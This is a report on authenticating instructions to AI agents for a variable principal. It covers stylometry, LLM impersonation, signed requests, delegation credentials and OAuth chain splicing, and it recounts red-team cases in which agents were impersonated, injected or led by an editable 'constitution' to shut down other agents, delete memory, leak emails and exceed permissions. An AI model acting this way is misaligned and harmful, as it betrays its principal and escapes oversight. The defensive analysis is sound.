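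A bigger problem is that the owners and the impostors used different computers, so the model may partly have been telling computers apart. None of the students would lend a machine for the attacks, so every impostor worked on one the researchers had prepared. An earlier report, Ben Salem and Stolfo's *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach*, suggests how much this could matter. With five measures of activity, their model caught 86% of impostor periods with a 12.6% false alarm rate. Adding the number of running processes and the number of open document editors raised detection to 100% and cut false alarms to 0.1%. The number of running processes depends heavily on the machine, whoever is using it. The later version dropped both measures but still compared people on different computers.

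The model also detects strangers, so it may not distinguish the owner from someone who knows her files. Mara's bookkeeper, for example, knows where she keeps the invoices and would not need to search for them. Ben Salem and Stolfo leave distinguishing an owner from other legitimate users to future work, and they exclude deliberate imitation from their scope. When they applied the same kind of classifier to the Unix commands, grouped into categories, it caught 95% of impostor blocks but also flagged 61% of genuine ones.

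Mara's agent manages her mailbox, so it may be able to see from the access log whether someone has been browsing through her folders. An agent that only receives messages cannot see this. If someone opened a year of old supplier emails an hour before the $48,000 request arrived, that would be better evidence of an intruder than the time of day the request arrived.

### What stays the same in an erratic person

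Mara's daily decisions, such as when to work and whom to pay, vary most. Traits she doesn't consciously choose, such as her knowledge of her own business and her small habits of wording, are more likely to stay stable.

There is good evidence that habits of wording can identify people. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, compared Amazon reviews of about 700 words each. No reviewer had written twice about the same category of product, so a shared topic could not reveal that two reviews had the same author. They used software to turn each review into a list of numbers representing its style, then measured the distance between the lists. With the best of six such programs, two reviews by one person were closer together than two by different people about 96% of the time.

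The method would work less well for an agent than that result suggests. The average distances for the two kinds of pair were about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If both sets of distances followed bell curves of equal width, a check that wrongly refused the real author 1% of the time would catch about 55% of strangers, even if none of them tried to imitate the author.

Some of the most useful habits for identifying a writer are grammatical. LambdaG, a method for checking authorship, hides the words that carry the topic and analyses patterns in words such as "of" and "which". An imitator may notice a habit but not how the writer uses it. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife in 2012 and wrote emails as her for almost three years. He had noticed that she often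 used semicolons and copied the habit. Forensic linguists could tell his emails from hers because she used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

Mara's dictation program and AI drafting tool, however, remove many such habits before a message reaches the agent.

### Can a language model imitate someone's writing?

People could imitate each other's writing style before language models existed. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes a test in which Brennan and Greenstadt asked volunteers to read 2,500 words by the novelist Cormac McCarthy and then describe their own day in his style. Two of the authorship-identification programs they tested attributed the results to McCarthy about half the time. His style is unusually easy to recognise, and those programs are old, but the volunteers had no special training.

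Results seem to conflict on how well language models can imitate a person's writing. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) report that their impersonation attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time against an authorship verification system, software that judges whether a given person wrote a text. Zeng and Nini found that imitations by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, mostly failed.

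Zeng and Nini gave the model samples of a target person's writing and had it rewrite someone else's text in that style. The texts were company emails, text messages and tweets. They tried four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a single sentence of instruction, and the most elaborate had the model draw up several plans, vote on them, write five drafts and vote again. They then used six verification methods to compare each imitation with the target's real writing. Most of the results favoured someone other than the target as the author, and the elaborate prompts did no better than the simple one. The methods rejected imitations with the least confidence for emails, which matter most for Mara.

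Two of the methods, STAR and LUAR, rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected real writing by other people. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because the model's vocabulary was too varied, as it repeated itself less than people do. They suggest that STAR and LUAR may have been detecting AI writing as well as checking authorship. If so, such methods would also tend to reject messages that Mara really sent but wrote with her drafting tool. None of the tests measured how often this happens.

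Gupta and Ishihara compared six newer models. Each model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and then wrote a review of a different kind of product, imitating that person. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the real reviews was below the threshold that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 2.5% and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. The two OpenAI models and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

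Gemini got most of its advantage by copying. Under each of the two prompts, its reviews contained around 700 sentences that exactly matched the originals, compared with 58 matches among the reviewers' own texts. Gemini copied even when the prompt told it not to. Gupta and Ishihara reasonably conclude that this isn't real imitation of style, but the distinction wouldn't matter to a fraudster. If he has Mara's sent mail, he can paste in her own sentences without using a language model. Her agent could search for copied sentences, but people also reuse their own phrases, especially in routine messages such as payment orders.

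Several differences in method help to explain the gap between 78% and almost nothing:

- **What the figure describes.** The 78% is the highest success rate that Alperin and colleagues reported. Zeng and Nini mostly report averages, which can be poor even if a few imitations get through.
- **The defence.** Alperin and colleagues attacked one verification system. Zeng and Nini used six, and one of them, AdHominem, often could not decide either way.
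- **The attacker's effort.** Gupta and Ishihara describe the 2025 attacks as more strategic than simple prompting. Both 2026 studies deliberately modelled a criminal with little skill who just asks a chatbot.

Neither 2026 study let the attacker test drafts against the verification software and keep the best one, but both list this as future work. It would not be hard to do, because LUAR, which both studies used, is free to download. Style checks probably catch a careless forger who pastes a few of Mara's emails into a chatbot. For a forger who tests his drafts first, the 2025 result is a better indication of the risk, although it comes from only one system.

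The models are also changing quickly. Gupta and Ishihara generated their texts in December 2025 and January 2026, so their results may not hold for models released since. They therefore call for regular retesting.

### Variable principals and AI agents

The experiments provide little evidence about people like Mara, and Gupta and Ishihara deliberately excluded such people from theirs. They found that some reviewers' own texts differed from each other as much as texts by different people, so they kept only the 100 most consistent of 2,144 reviewers. Their success rates therefore apply to attacks on unusually consistent writers.

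Even among those 100, five of the six models did worse at imitating the less consistent writers. Part of this pattern is probably built into the measurement. If someone's texts vary widely, any new text will tend to be far from them on average, including one she wrote herself. A fixed limit that rejects more forgeries for this reason will also reject more of her own messages, so it would be a mistake to rely on a variable style for protection.

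Short instructions are another obstacle. Zeng and Nini tested their methods on about 500 words and punctuation marks of disputed text from each Twitter user, and the Amazon reviews were longer. An instruction to pay a supplier may be only 40 words, much of it a name, an amount and an account number.

The separation between users was much smaller in *PromptPrint*, whose prompts are close to instructions, than in the Amazon reviews. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, built 75 login scenarios, some normal and some suspicious, and tested whether three small language models could tell them apart from descriptions. The best, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, detected 88% of the suspicious ones, while two standard monitoring tools detected 31% and 25%. Judging by its scores, it wrongly flagged two of the 24 normal scenarios. This is encouraging for spotting an attack on an account, but recognising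 suspicious login patterns is easier than deciding whether a particular erratic person is behind them.

None of these experiments gave an agent an unpredictable principal's real history and asked it to pick out forged instructions. Until someone runs that test, Mara's agent should give style little weight as evidence for or against a message being hers. The 3 a.m. message could sound unlike her because she used her drafting tool, or like her because someone copied from her sent mail.

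## Tying the principal to an account or key

An erratic principal's habits are weak evidence of her identity, so her agent needs to rely on something an impostor can't learn by reading her mail. The simplest option is to check the account a message comes from. One test by Shapira and colleagues shows how an agent can get even this check wrong.

Their agents talked to people mainly on Discord, a chat service where anyone can change their display name but each account keeps a permanent user ID. A researcher repeatedly asked one agent, Ash, for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

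Next, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". This time Ash accepted an order to shut down and, as instructed, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of people. The researcher also renamed Ash and reassigned administrative access.

Ash failed in the new channel because it inferred who was writing from the display name and tone, which anyone can copy. It also had no access to the earlier conversation, so its suspicion did not carry over. Its success in the first channel had probably depended on that conversation. There, Ash could tell that "Chris" had the same ID as the person it had just refused, so it did not need to know the real Chris's ID.

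Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that it is available in every channel. They consider this only a partial fix, because it is specific to Discord and agents often work across several services. For Mara's agent, the closest equivalent is her email address, but if someone had stolen her password and sent the 3 a.m. message from her account, it would still pass a check of the sender's address.

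In other tests, researchers succeeded without impersonating anyone. The agents carried out most requests from people who did not own them, as long as the request did not look openly harmful. One researcher claimed his request was urgent and got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the number and bank details. The agents clearly paid more attention to the content of a request than to who made it, though Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not try to estimate how common they are.

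### Why text cannot prove where it came from

Better training can't give a model information that the text does not contain, though it could make the model less likely to accept a copied name. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a company's financial documents and email a summary. The model receives any instruction planted in those documents in the same stream of text as the user's request. An attacker can write that instruction in the user's style, sign it with the user's name and include any phrase that would make a genuine request convincing.

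Developers do add labels from outside the text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes a message format in which the application gives every message a role, such as "developer", "user" or "tool", so the model cannot change it. These labels are useful, but only as reliable as the application. If Mara's email program passes every message from her address to the model as a "user" message, an impostor who writes from that address gets a user's authority. OpenAI also describes the user role as a "catch-all" for data that a developer wants to give the model, so a "user" label doesn't always mean that a person wrote the message.

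Prompt injection can be seen as mistaken identity, in which the agent gives the writer of a document the trust that belongs to its principal. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Kexin Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion". One person sorted all the papers, so the categories may make the pattern look neater than it is. The diagnosis still implies that an agent should not treat a web page, an incoming email or a tool's output as its principal's words, however reasonable the content.

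Memory is a harder case because the agent wrote it. In OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents in Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent can edit its memory files and operating instructions. A researcher persuaded one agent, Ash, to help write a "constitution" for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the constitution in its memory file, but the text stayed on a web page that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. Ash followed the new rules. It tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the server, sent unauthorized emails and passed the constitution on to other agents.

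An agent's memory can also contain false permissions when nobody is attacking it. Long-running agents replace most of their history with a summary to save space. Wenhui Chu's *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) checked such summaries against a record of what the agent was allowed to do. Permissions that nobody had given appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. These false permissions seem to have led to some unauthorized actions. Agents acted without authorization in 24 of 120 runs, and replacing the false approvals with neutral text cut this to 7. Chu chose that comparison after seeing the data, and the effect was weaker in a later set, where the number fell from 17 to 11 out of 48.

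If Mara's agent has a note that reads "Mara approved the new supplier", it should use the note to find the original approval, not as a substitute for it.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's 2025 rules give "no authority" to tool outputs, quoted text or the model's own earlier messages, unless a genuine instruction delegates authority to them. When it is unclear where an instruction came from, the model should lean towards asking the user before it does anything with serious consequences. In one example, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The model should notice that this is odd and ask. This works for clumsy attacks, but if the attacker had only replaced a supplier's account number with his own, the page would have looked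 normal.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main risks. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Such context can help an agent interpret Mara's order, for instance by showing which currency she usually means, but it does not show that she gave the order. Mowshowitz also notes that the rule on limiting side effects is now a default that users can override, so an impostor whom the model takes for the user could presumably override it too.

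Anthropic's rules, described earlier, also call for caution about unverified claims and instructions in documents. Both companies are right not to accept a claim of identity as proof. But they acknowledge that their models do not always follow their rules. Before $48,000 leaves Mara's account, there should be a check that still works when the model makes a mistake.

### Signing each instruction

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes one such check, a gateway program that sits between the agent and its tools. The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no password. The model can request a payment, but the gateway approves or blocks it.

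The process begins with enrolment, when the gateway gives Mara a secret key and records her as the owner. This has to happen over a route that an impostor doesn't control, ideally in person, because if an impostor enrols under Mara's name, the gateway will treat them as Mara from then on.

The key has to be stored where the model can't read it. Mara's phone holds one copy and the gateway holds the other. If the key were in the agent's instructions, memory or files, an attacker could trick the model into revealing it.

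When Mara sends an instruction, her phone uses the key to calculate a code:

- code = HMAC(key; user ID, session ID, hash of the message, nonce, time)

The hash is a short string calculated from the message, and changing a single character of the message produces a completely different hash. The nonce is a random number used only once. HMAC is a standard way of combining a secret key with data so that nobody without the key can feasibly work out the right code. Mara doesn't see any of this, and the code works the same way whether she writes at noon or at 3 a.m., in full sentences or in fragments.

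The gateway checks the message before it gives the session any authority. It first checks that the time is within 300 seconds of its own clock. It then calculates the code itself and compares the two. Finally, it checks that it has not seen the nonce before. Each part of the code blocks a different attack:

| What an impostor tries | Why the gateway rejects it |
|---|---|
| Writing under Mara's name | He can't produce the right code without her key |
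| Changing the amount in a message she signed | The hash no longer matches |
| Sending her signed message a second time (a replay) | The gateway has already seen the nonce |
| Holding back her message and delivering it an hour later | The time is too old |
| Copying her signed message into another conversation | The session ID is wrong |

The gateway needs to check both the nonce and the time. If it checked only the time, an impostor could resend "pay $48,000" as often as he liked for five minutes. The nonce prevents this, but without the time, the gateway would have to store every nonce forever. With both, it can delete a nonce once the message is too old to be accepted.

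The last step ties the agent's actions to the verified message. The first verified message assigns the conversation to one user, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that conversation. Each new verified message becomes the active one for a limited time. To use a tool, the agent must supply the active message's ID. The gateway looks up the sender's role and checks whether that role may use the tool in this way.

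This deals with both causes of Ash's failure. A display name has no effect on the code, so the false Chris would not have had an owner's authority in the private channel. Ash also would not have needed to remember its earlier suspicion, because every new conversation starts with no authority.

### What the signature should cover

An active message shows who last gave an instruction, but not whether the agent is doing what that person asked. Suppose Mara signs a message asking for a summary of an invoice, and the invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to pay $48,000. If the agent obeys the hidden text, the payment request will carry the ID of Mara's genuine message. Kodathala acknowledges that the identity check can't stop this and only the limits on Mara's own powers can.

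One solution is to make the signature cover the action itself. In *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026), the signed part of a request contains templates for the permitted actions, including limits on details such as amounts. Software separates this part from the rest of the request, which cannot authorize any action. The paper proves that an attacker who can't forge signatures or find two different inputs with the same hash has only a negligible chance of getting an unauthorized action through. The proof does not help if the signed template is too broad, because a template that allows "any payment today" would also allow the payment to the fraudster.

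Agents also break requests into smaller ones, which an attacker may be able to influence. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signing every prompt and linking each derived prompt to the original. A derived prompt can add restrictions but never remove them.

For payments, Mara's phone should sign the supplier's name, the account number, the amount and the currency. A signature on "please pay them today" would leave the agent to fill in the account number from an email that anyone could have written.

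### How well the gateway did in tests

Kodathala gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios adapted from the incidents that Shapira and colleagues reported. Each model faced each scenario five times and failed it if it took a dangerous action in any run. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. The most expensive model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, refused four. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three. Newer models have since come out and may do better.

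A filter designed to catch harmful content flagged only four of the eight attacks, because they were phrased as ordinary requests. In a separate test of text length, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused an instruction to leak data when it was surrounded by about 500 tokens (word fragments) of text, but tried to carry it out at each of three longer lengths, from about 4,000 to 48,000 tokens.

With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous actions in the eight scenarios went through. Kodathala points out that this was almost guaranteed, because the test treated every attacker as a non-owner and the rules barred non-owners from using the relevant tools. The result does show that the protection no longer depends on the choice of model. The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide, compared with at least a second for the model to respond.

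Kodathala's comparison of three designs on nine attacks is more informative about signing. The full gateway blocked all nine. A version that checked the action the agent was attempting but not who had requested it blocked four. A version that checked only delegated credentials, with no rules about particular actions, blocked none. The five attacks that got past the second version involved tools the owner needs. A gateway that doesn't check who is asking has to allow such a tool for everyone or for no one. The two weaker versions were simplified imitations of other people's systems, so the figures show what each component adds but are weak evidence of how the original systems would perform.

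The most important result for Mara comes from banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The attacks were hidden in material that the agent read while working for its real user, so the identity check made no difference. The protection came from a list of known payees, which blocked seven actions that would have served the attacker. But the list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. Neither of the two models had completed any of the attacks without the gateway, so on this test the gateway did more harm than good. Mara often pays new suppliers, so a list of known payees would block many of her genuine orders. She would do better to sign the new payee's details.

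The gateway also protects only the tools that go through it. Kodathala tried it with two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools, and the model used those instead, bypassing the gateway. The strongest remedy is to keep passwords and banking codes on the gateway, which uses them only after it has approved an action. An agent that bypasses the gateway then can't make a payment. Kodathala designed both the system and the tests, so an independent attacker might find other ways around it.

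### Shared keys and public-key signatures

In aiAuthZ, Mara's phone and the gateway hold the same key. This is simple and fast, but whoever runs the gateway could produce a valid code in Mara's name. Someone who broke into the gateway and decrypted the stored keys could do the same for every user.

With a public-key signature, Mara's phone signs with a private key that stays on the phone. The gateway has only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. An intruder who takes over the gateway can still approve payments, but he can't forge Mara's signature to show that she ordered them.

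The difference matters when people disagree about what happened. Suppose Mara's accountant asks for proof that she ordered the $48,000 payment. A shared-key code proves it only to someone who trusts the gateway's operator. A public-key signature can convince an outsider, a property security engineers call non-repudiation. It also makes it harder for Mara to disown a payment that a thief signed on her phone.

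According to Kodathala, public-key signatures take more work to manage the keys and delay each message longer. The delay is unlikely to matter when the model takes 1 to 12 seconds to respond. A public-key signature seems the better choice for an agent that can make large payments.

### When the right key is in the wrong hands

A valid signature shows that someone or something used Mara's key. A thief who picks up her unlocked phone can sign as her. Requiring a fingerprint before each payment makes this harder but does not protect her if someone forces her to touch the sensor.

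If Mara lends her assistant the phone and its PIN, the agent can't tell which of them is using her key, just as it couldn't with a shared email account. The assistant should have a separate key with a lower spending limit. People share accounts because it is convenient, so getting a new key has to be easier than borrowing Mara's phone.

Software can also sign when nobody is present. OpenClaw, for example, wakes an agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and it can run tasks at set times. A gateway that requires a recent message from a person would block many of these tasks. If a program signs them with Mara's key, anyone who can edit the checklist can give orders in her name, so a scheduled task needs its own identity and key, with permission to do only that task. Kodathala's design has a "system" role for such cases. If Mara's laptop automatically signs every email she sends, malware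 on it could also send emails signed with her key.

Signing can also cause false refusals. If Mara signs an order on a plane and her phone sends it two hours later, the order will fail the 300-second check. The phone should sign orders when it sends them, or ask her to sign again once it is back online.

### Lost keys and account recovery

Mara will eventually lose her phone, forget her PIN or arrive in Hong Kong with a broken screen, and she will need a way to replace her key. An impostor who can't forge her signature will try to use the same process, so her account is only as secure as the easiest way to get a new key.

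The person who may have written the 3 a.m. message could easily get past many familiar recovery methods. If he controls her email account, he will receive any reset link sent there and can find the answers to many security questions in her old emails. An agent that handles recovery itself by judging how convincing someone sounds is again relying on name and tone.

Variable principals are also harder to protect from forged recovery requests, because they make more genuine ones. Suppose an impostor tries to recover a given account once every ten years. A steady principal who loses a key every five years makes two genuine requests in that time, so one request in three is forged. Every request deserves a careful check, and she will rarely mind. If Mara needs recovery six times a year, she makes 60 genuine requests in ten years, and only one in 61 is forged. Whoever handles her requests will get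 used to approving them, and Mara will press for a quicker procedure.

The best way to reduce this risk is to make recovery rare. Mara can enrol a second key in advance, such as a small hardware key that she carries separately from her phone, and leave a third in the office safe. If she loses her phone, she then switches to another key and cancels the one on the phone. Until she cancels it, whoever finds the phone could keep trying to use it.

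If Mara loses every key, the system can impose a waiting period and alert her colleagues, so that someone has time to object to a fraudulent request. It can also give the new key a low spending limit at first. These measures bring back the trade-off between the two kinds of error, since a two-day wait might expose an impostor but could also make Mara miss a shipment. She should set the length of the wait in advance, because an impostor would also ask for an exception. The agents that rejected every proof from a researcher claiming to be their locked-out owner had no recovery procedure, so they could not have let a real owner back in either.

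### Checking Mara's message

The 3 a.m. message is unsigned, and whether that matters depends on whether Mara usually signs her messages. If she has never enrolled a key, all her messages are unsigned, so the missing signature is not evidence of whether she sent this one.

Suppose Mara has enrolled, and 2% of forgers manage to obtain and use a key. If she signs 95% of her payment orders, a forger's order is about 20 times as likely as hers to be unsigned (98% against 5%). If she forgets half the time, it is only about twice as likely (98% against 50%). An agent that makes exceptions for forgetfulness therefore loses most of the evidence a missing signature could provide. A firm rule that no unsigned order can move money avoids this and would also give Mara a reason to remember to sign.

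Under that rule, the agent can still use the email as information. It can fill in a payment form with the supplier's name, the account number and the $48,000, then send it to Mara's enrolled phone for her to sign. Signing takes her a minute if she wrote the email, and anyone else who wrote it can't complete the payment without one of her keys. The gateway should also block the agent from using an earlier signed message for this payment, even if Mara signed a request for a hotel booking two minutes before the email arrived.

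If a second email claims that the principal's phone is dead, the agent should ask her to use her spare key. It should not start recovery by replying to the email, since the reply would go to whoever controls the email account.

If Mara has not enrolled, the agent can't solve the problem that night by offering to enrol her. It would give a key to whoever wrote the message, and every later order signed with that key would pass the check.

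## Delegating authority in advance with signed credentials

If Mara had to sign every payment, an impostor couldn't authorize one with a forged email, but she would spend much of her day approving routine bills. A delegation credential, a signed, limited and revocable statement of what an agent may do for its principal, can spare her most of that work. Mara sets the limits when she is calm and signs them with her enrolled key. Until the credential expires, software checks each payment against those limits. The check doesn't depend on the timing or wording of her requests, so it works the same however erratic she is that week.

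This suits Mara because the amount she will risk probably varies less than her behaviour does. On Sunday she may not know where she will be on Thursday or what she will want to buy, but she can already decide that no email should be enough to authorise sending $48,000 to a stranger.

### The fields of a delegation credential

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a credential that lets an outsider check whether it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person allowed the action. The design extends OpenID Connect, a widely used system through which identity providers such as Google confirm a user's identity to other websites.

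| Field | What it contains | Example for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | A reference to an ID token, the identity provider's signed record of who the user is | Mara, owner of the company |
| Agent | A reference to a second token with the agent's unique identifier and, if useful, its abilities and limitations | Her payments agent, which can't listen to voicemail |
| Permitted actions | The tasks the agent may do and the resources it may use | Paying invoices from the company's main account |
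| Context limits | The setting in which the permissions apply | Company purchases, not private ones |
| Expiry | An end date, an address for checking whether the user has revoked the credential, or both | Next Sunday at 6 p.m., New York time |
| Signature | The user's digital signature | Made with the key in her phone |

The references can be hashes of the other two tokens, so putting a different agent into the credential would invalidate Mara's signature. A bank that receives a payment request from the agent would check the signature, the two tokens and the expiry date, then compare the payment with the limits.

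The agent's limitations can matter as much as its identity. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary password. The agent can only read text, so it recommends a diagnosis without considering a specialist's video assessment. If the portal had received notice of this limitation, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

South and colleagues allow the credential to be based on something as simple as an email account. Mara should use the key on her phone instead, because an impostor who stole her email password could choose the limits himself.

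### Turning plain language into rules

Mara will want to describe the limits in her own words, but a payment system needs rules that it can check without interpretation. South and colleagues suggest a procedure with three steps:

1. The user writes what the agent may do.
2. A language model translates this into a formal policy.
3. The user reads the policy, corrects it and approves it.

In an example from South and colleagues, a user gives an agent access to the folders about "projectAlpha" but not to the financial ones. The model lists the project's folders and blocks one called "financials2023". But a financial folder added to the project next year won't be on the list. They call this kind of problem contextual drift.

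Suppose Mara writes, "This week, pay our regular suppliers, but ask me about anything big." Each part of the sentence could go wrong:

- The model might take "regular suppliers" to mean the 12 companies she has paid at least three times in the past year. One of them may be a company she no longer trusts.
- It might set "big" at $25,000 when she was thinking in Hong Kong dollars. If the rule covers only single payments, two payments of $24,000 would also get through.
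- It might end "this week" at midnight on Sunday in New York, which in winter is 1 p.m. on Monday in Hong Kong.

Mara can catch such errors when she reviews the policy, but South and colleagues warn that people miss subtle mistakes, especially in long policies. An attacker might also use prompt injection to make the model draft wider limits than she asked for. South and colleagues give no error rate for the translation and leave testing its reliability to future work. They do not consider plain language reliable enough to enforce limits by itself, so they would base the rules on resources, such as particular accounts and files, which software can list and check. They would treat descriptions of tasks as guidance.

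Mara would probably find mistakes in the draft rules more easily by looking at their results. The agent could run the rules on her last hundred payments and show her which ones they would have blocked. A variable principal's history contains many of the odd cases she would forget to mention.

### Passing authority from one agent to another

Mara's agent may hand part of a job to another agent, which then needs some of the first agent's authority. OAuth, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's flight bookings without the airline password, already supports this through token exchange, specified in RFC 8693. A program called an authorization server issues tokens, which are small signed files that give their holders limited access.

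Suppose Mara's office agent wants a translation agent to read a supplier's contract. It sends the server two tokens. The subject token shows that the office agent is acting for Mara, and the actor token identifies the translation agent. The server checks both and issues a new token that includes these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "mara",
  "act": {
    "sub": "translation-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "office-agent" }
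  }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) identifies the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer "act" (actor) identifies the agent now acting for her, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed the work on. Under RFC 8693, a service deciding whether to allow an action may consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor; earlier actors are "informational only".

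Authority should shrink at each step. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as a defining constraint on delegated identity, since otherwise an agent at the end of the chain could do things that the person at the start never allowed. In symbols, if P is a set of permitted actions:

- P(Mara) ⊇ P(office agent) ⊇ P(translation agent)

The office agent may read all of Mara's mail and pay her suppliers, but the translation agent should get permission to read one contract and nothing else.

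When two agents belong to different organisations, the agent receiving a permission may interpret it differently from the agent that sent it. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent restate the permission in precise terms. In their example, a project agent forwards a request for financial data to an accounting agent. The accounting agent replies that it understands the request as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the project agent approves that interpretation.

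Cryptography can prevent a later agent from widening its permissions, but as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out, a model may have chosen the original permissions. If that model gave the office agent too many permissions, every agent after it can also receive too many without breaking the rule against widening them.

Enforcing a budget also takes more than the narrowing rule. If the office agent can spend $60,000 a week and passes the same limit to two purchasing agents, neither has more authority than the office agent had, but together they can spend $120,000 a week. The payment system has to keep one running total for all of them.

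### Chain splicing

In February 2026, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* described how an attacker could obtain a genuine token for a delegation that never happened. Suppose Mara's company has two legitimate chains:

- Mara → office agent → translation agent, for contracts
- bookkeeper → accounts agent → payments agent, for invoices

Suppose an attacker takes over the office agent, which holds a token for Mara. He also gets a credential that identifies the payments agent, perhaps from a log that both agents can read. He sends Mara's token to the authorization server as the subject token and the payments agent's credential as the actor token. Both are valid, and RFC 8693 does not require the server to check that they belong to the same job. The server therefore signs a new token that shows the payments agent acting for Mara at the office agent's request.

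The harm depends on what the token allows. If the office agent could already pay suppliers, the attacker mostly gains a false record naming the wrong agent. If the agent could only read documents and the server doesn't widen permissions, the new token can't move money. The danger is greatest when a service gives extra powers to a particular agent. In one of the write-up's scenarios, a routine software release appears to come through an agent meant for emergencies, so it avoids the extra approvals that emergency work requires.

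RFC 8693's rule against relying on earlier actors doesn't fully protect services from spliced tokens, because the current actor in a spliced token is also wrong, and services are allowed to rely on it.

Members of the OAuth working group disagreed about what to do about the weakness. Jeff Lombardo, a security specialist at Amazon Web Services, told Chiradeep (2026), who had reported it, that each server should judge the risk for itself. Agents often choose their helpers as they go, so a server cannot know the whole chain when it issues the first token. Lombardo added that the real-world precedent cited in the write-up, a flaw in a Microsoft identity service, had different causes, including unsigned tokens. Chiradeep conceded that the connection was weaker than first presented, and made the modest and sensible request that the specification name the attacks so that developers would know to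 look for them.

The simplest defence is to address each token to the agent that should use it next. If Mara's token is addressed to the translation agent, the server rejects it when it arrives with the payments agent's credential. The office agent could get around this by first asking for a token addressed to the payments agent, so the server also has to check whether Mara allows that delegation.

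Cancelling a chain is also difficult. If Mara withdraws her consent, agents further along may still hold tokens that work until they expire, and some may be able to renew them. Short token lifetimes help, as does a server that checks her consent before each renewal.

### Proposed standards for delegation chains

Several Internet-Drafts address the missing evidence. An Internet-Draft is a working document that expires within six months unless renewed. Individuals can submit one without endorsement from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards.

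*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the server sign a record of each step, including its permissions, which could never be wider than the previous step's. The server could also pause to ask the user for consent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six formats, three of which require each agent to sign proof of its own step. An earlier draft of that paper is dated 25 February, a day before the splicing report, so the work was not a response to it.

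*OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) also has each agent sign for its own part. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) adds a signed receipt from the issuer for each step. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent sign a token with narrower permissions for the next agent without contacting the server.

| Draft | Who signs each step | Version | Expires |
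|---|---|---|---|
| *OAuth Actor Receipts* | The token's issuer | April 2026 | 29 October 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | The server and, optionally, the agent that delegates | 00, 6 June 2026 | 8 December 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues | The server alone or, in the stricter formats, also the acting agent | 01, 15 June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| McGuinness | The acting agent | 00, 4 July 2026 | 5 January 2027 |
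| Li and colleagues | The agent that delegates | 03, 24 July 2026 | 25 January 2027 |

All five are individual submissions, and none is a standard. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Jenkins, Campbell and Parecki, 2026), a draft from the working group itself, covers the related problem of carrying identity and permissions from one organisation's systems to another's. It had reached version 17 by July.

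It matters which agent signs. In the example, the attacker controls the office agent, so requiring the delegating agent's signature would not stop him. If the payments agent also has to sign, he needs that agent's private key as well as a credential copied from a log. He could still succeed if he controlled both agents.

Even a perfect record of the chain does not solve Mara's original problem. Prasad and colleagues exclude the safety of the request itself from their draft. If the office agent accepts a forged email as real and passes on the payment request, every signature in the chain will still be genuine.

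### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed limits to purchases. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes two ways to use these signed permissions, which it calls "mandates."

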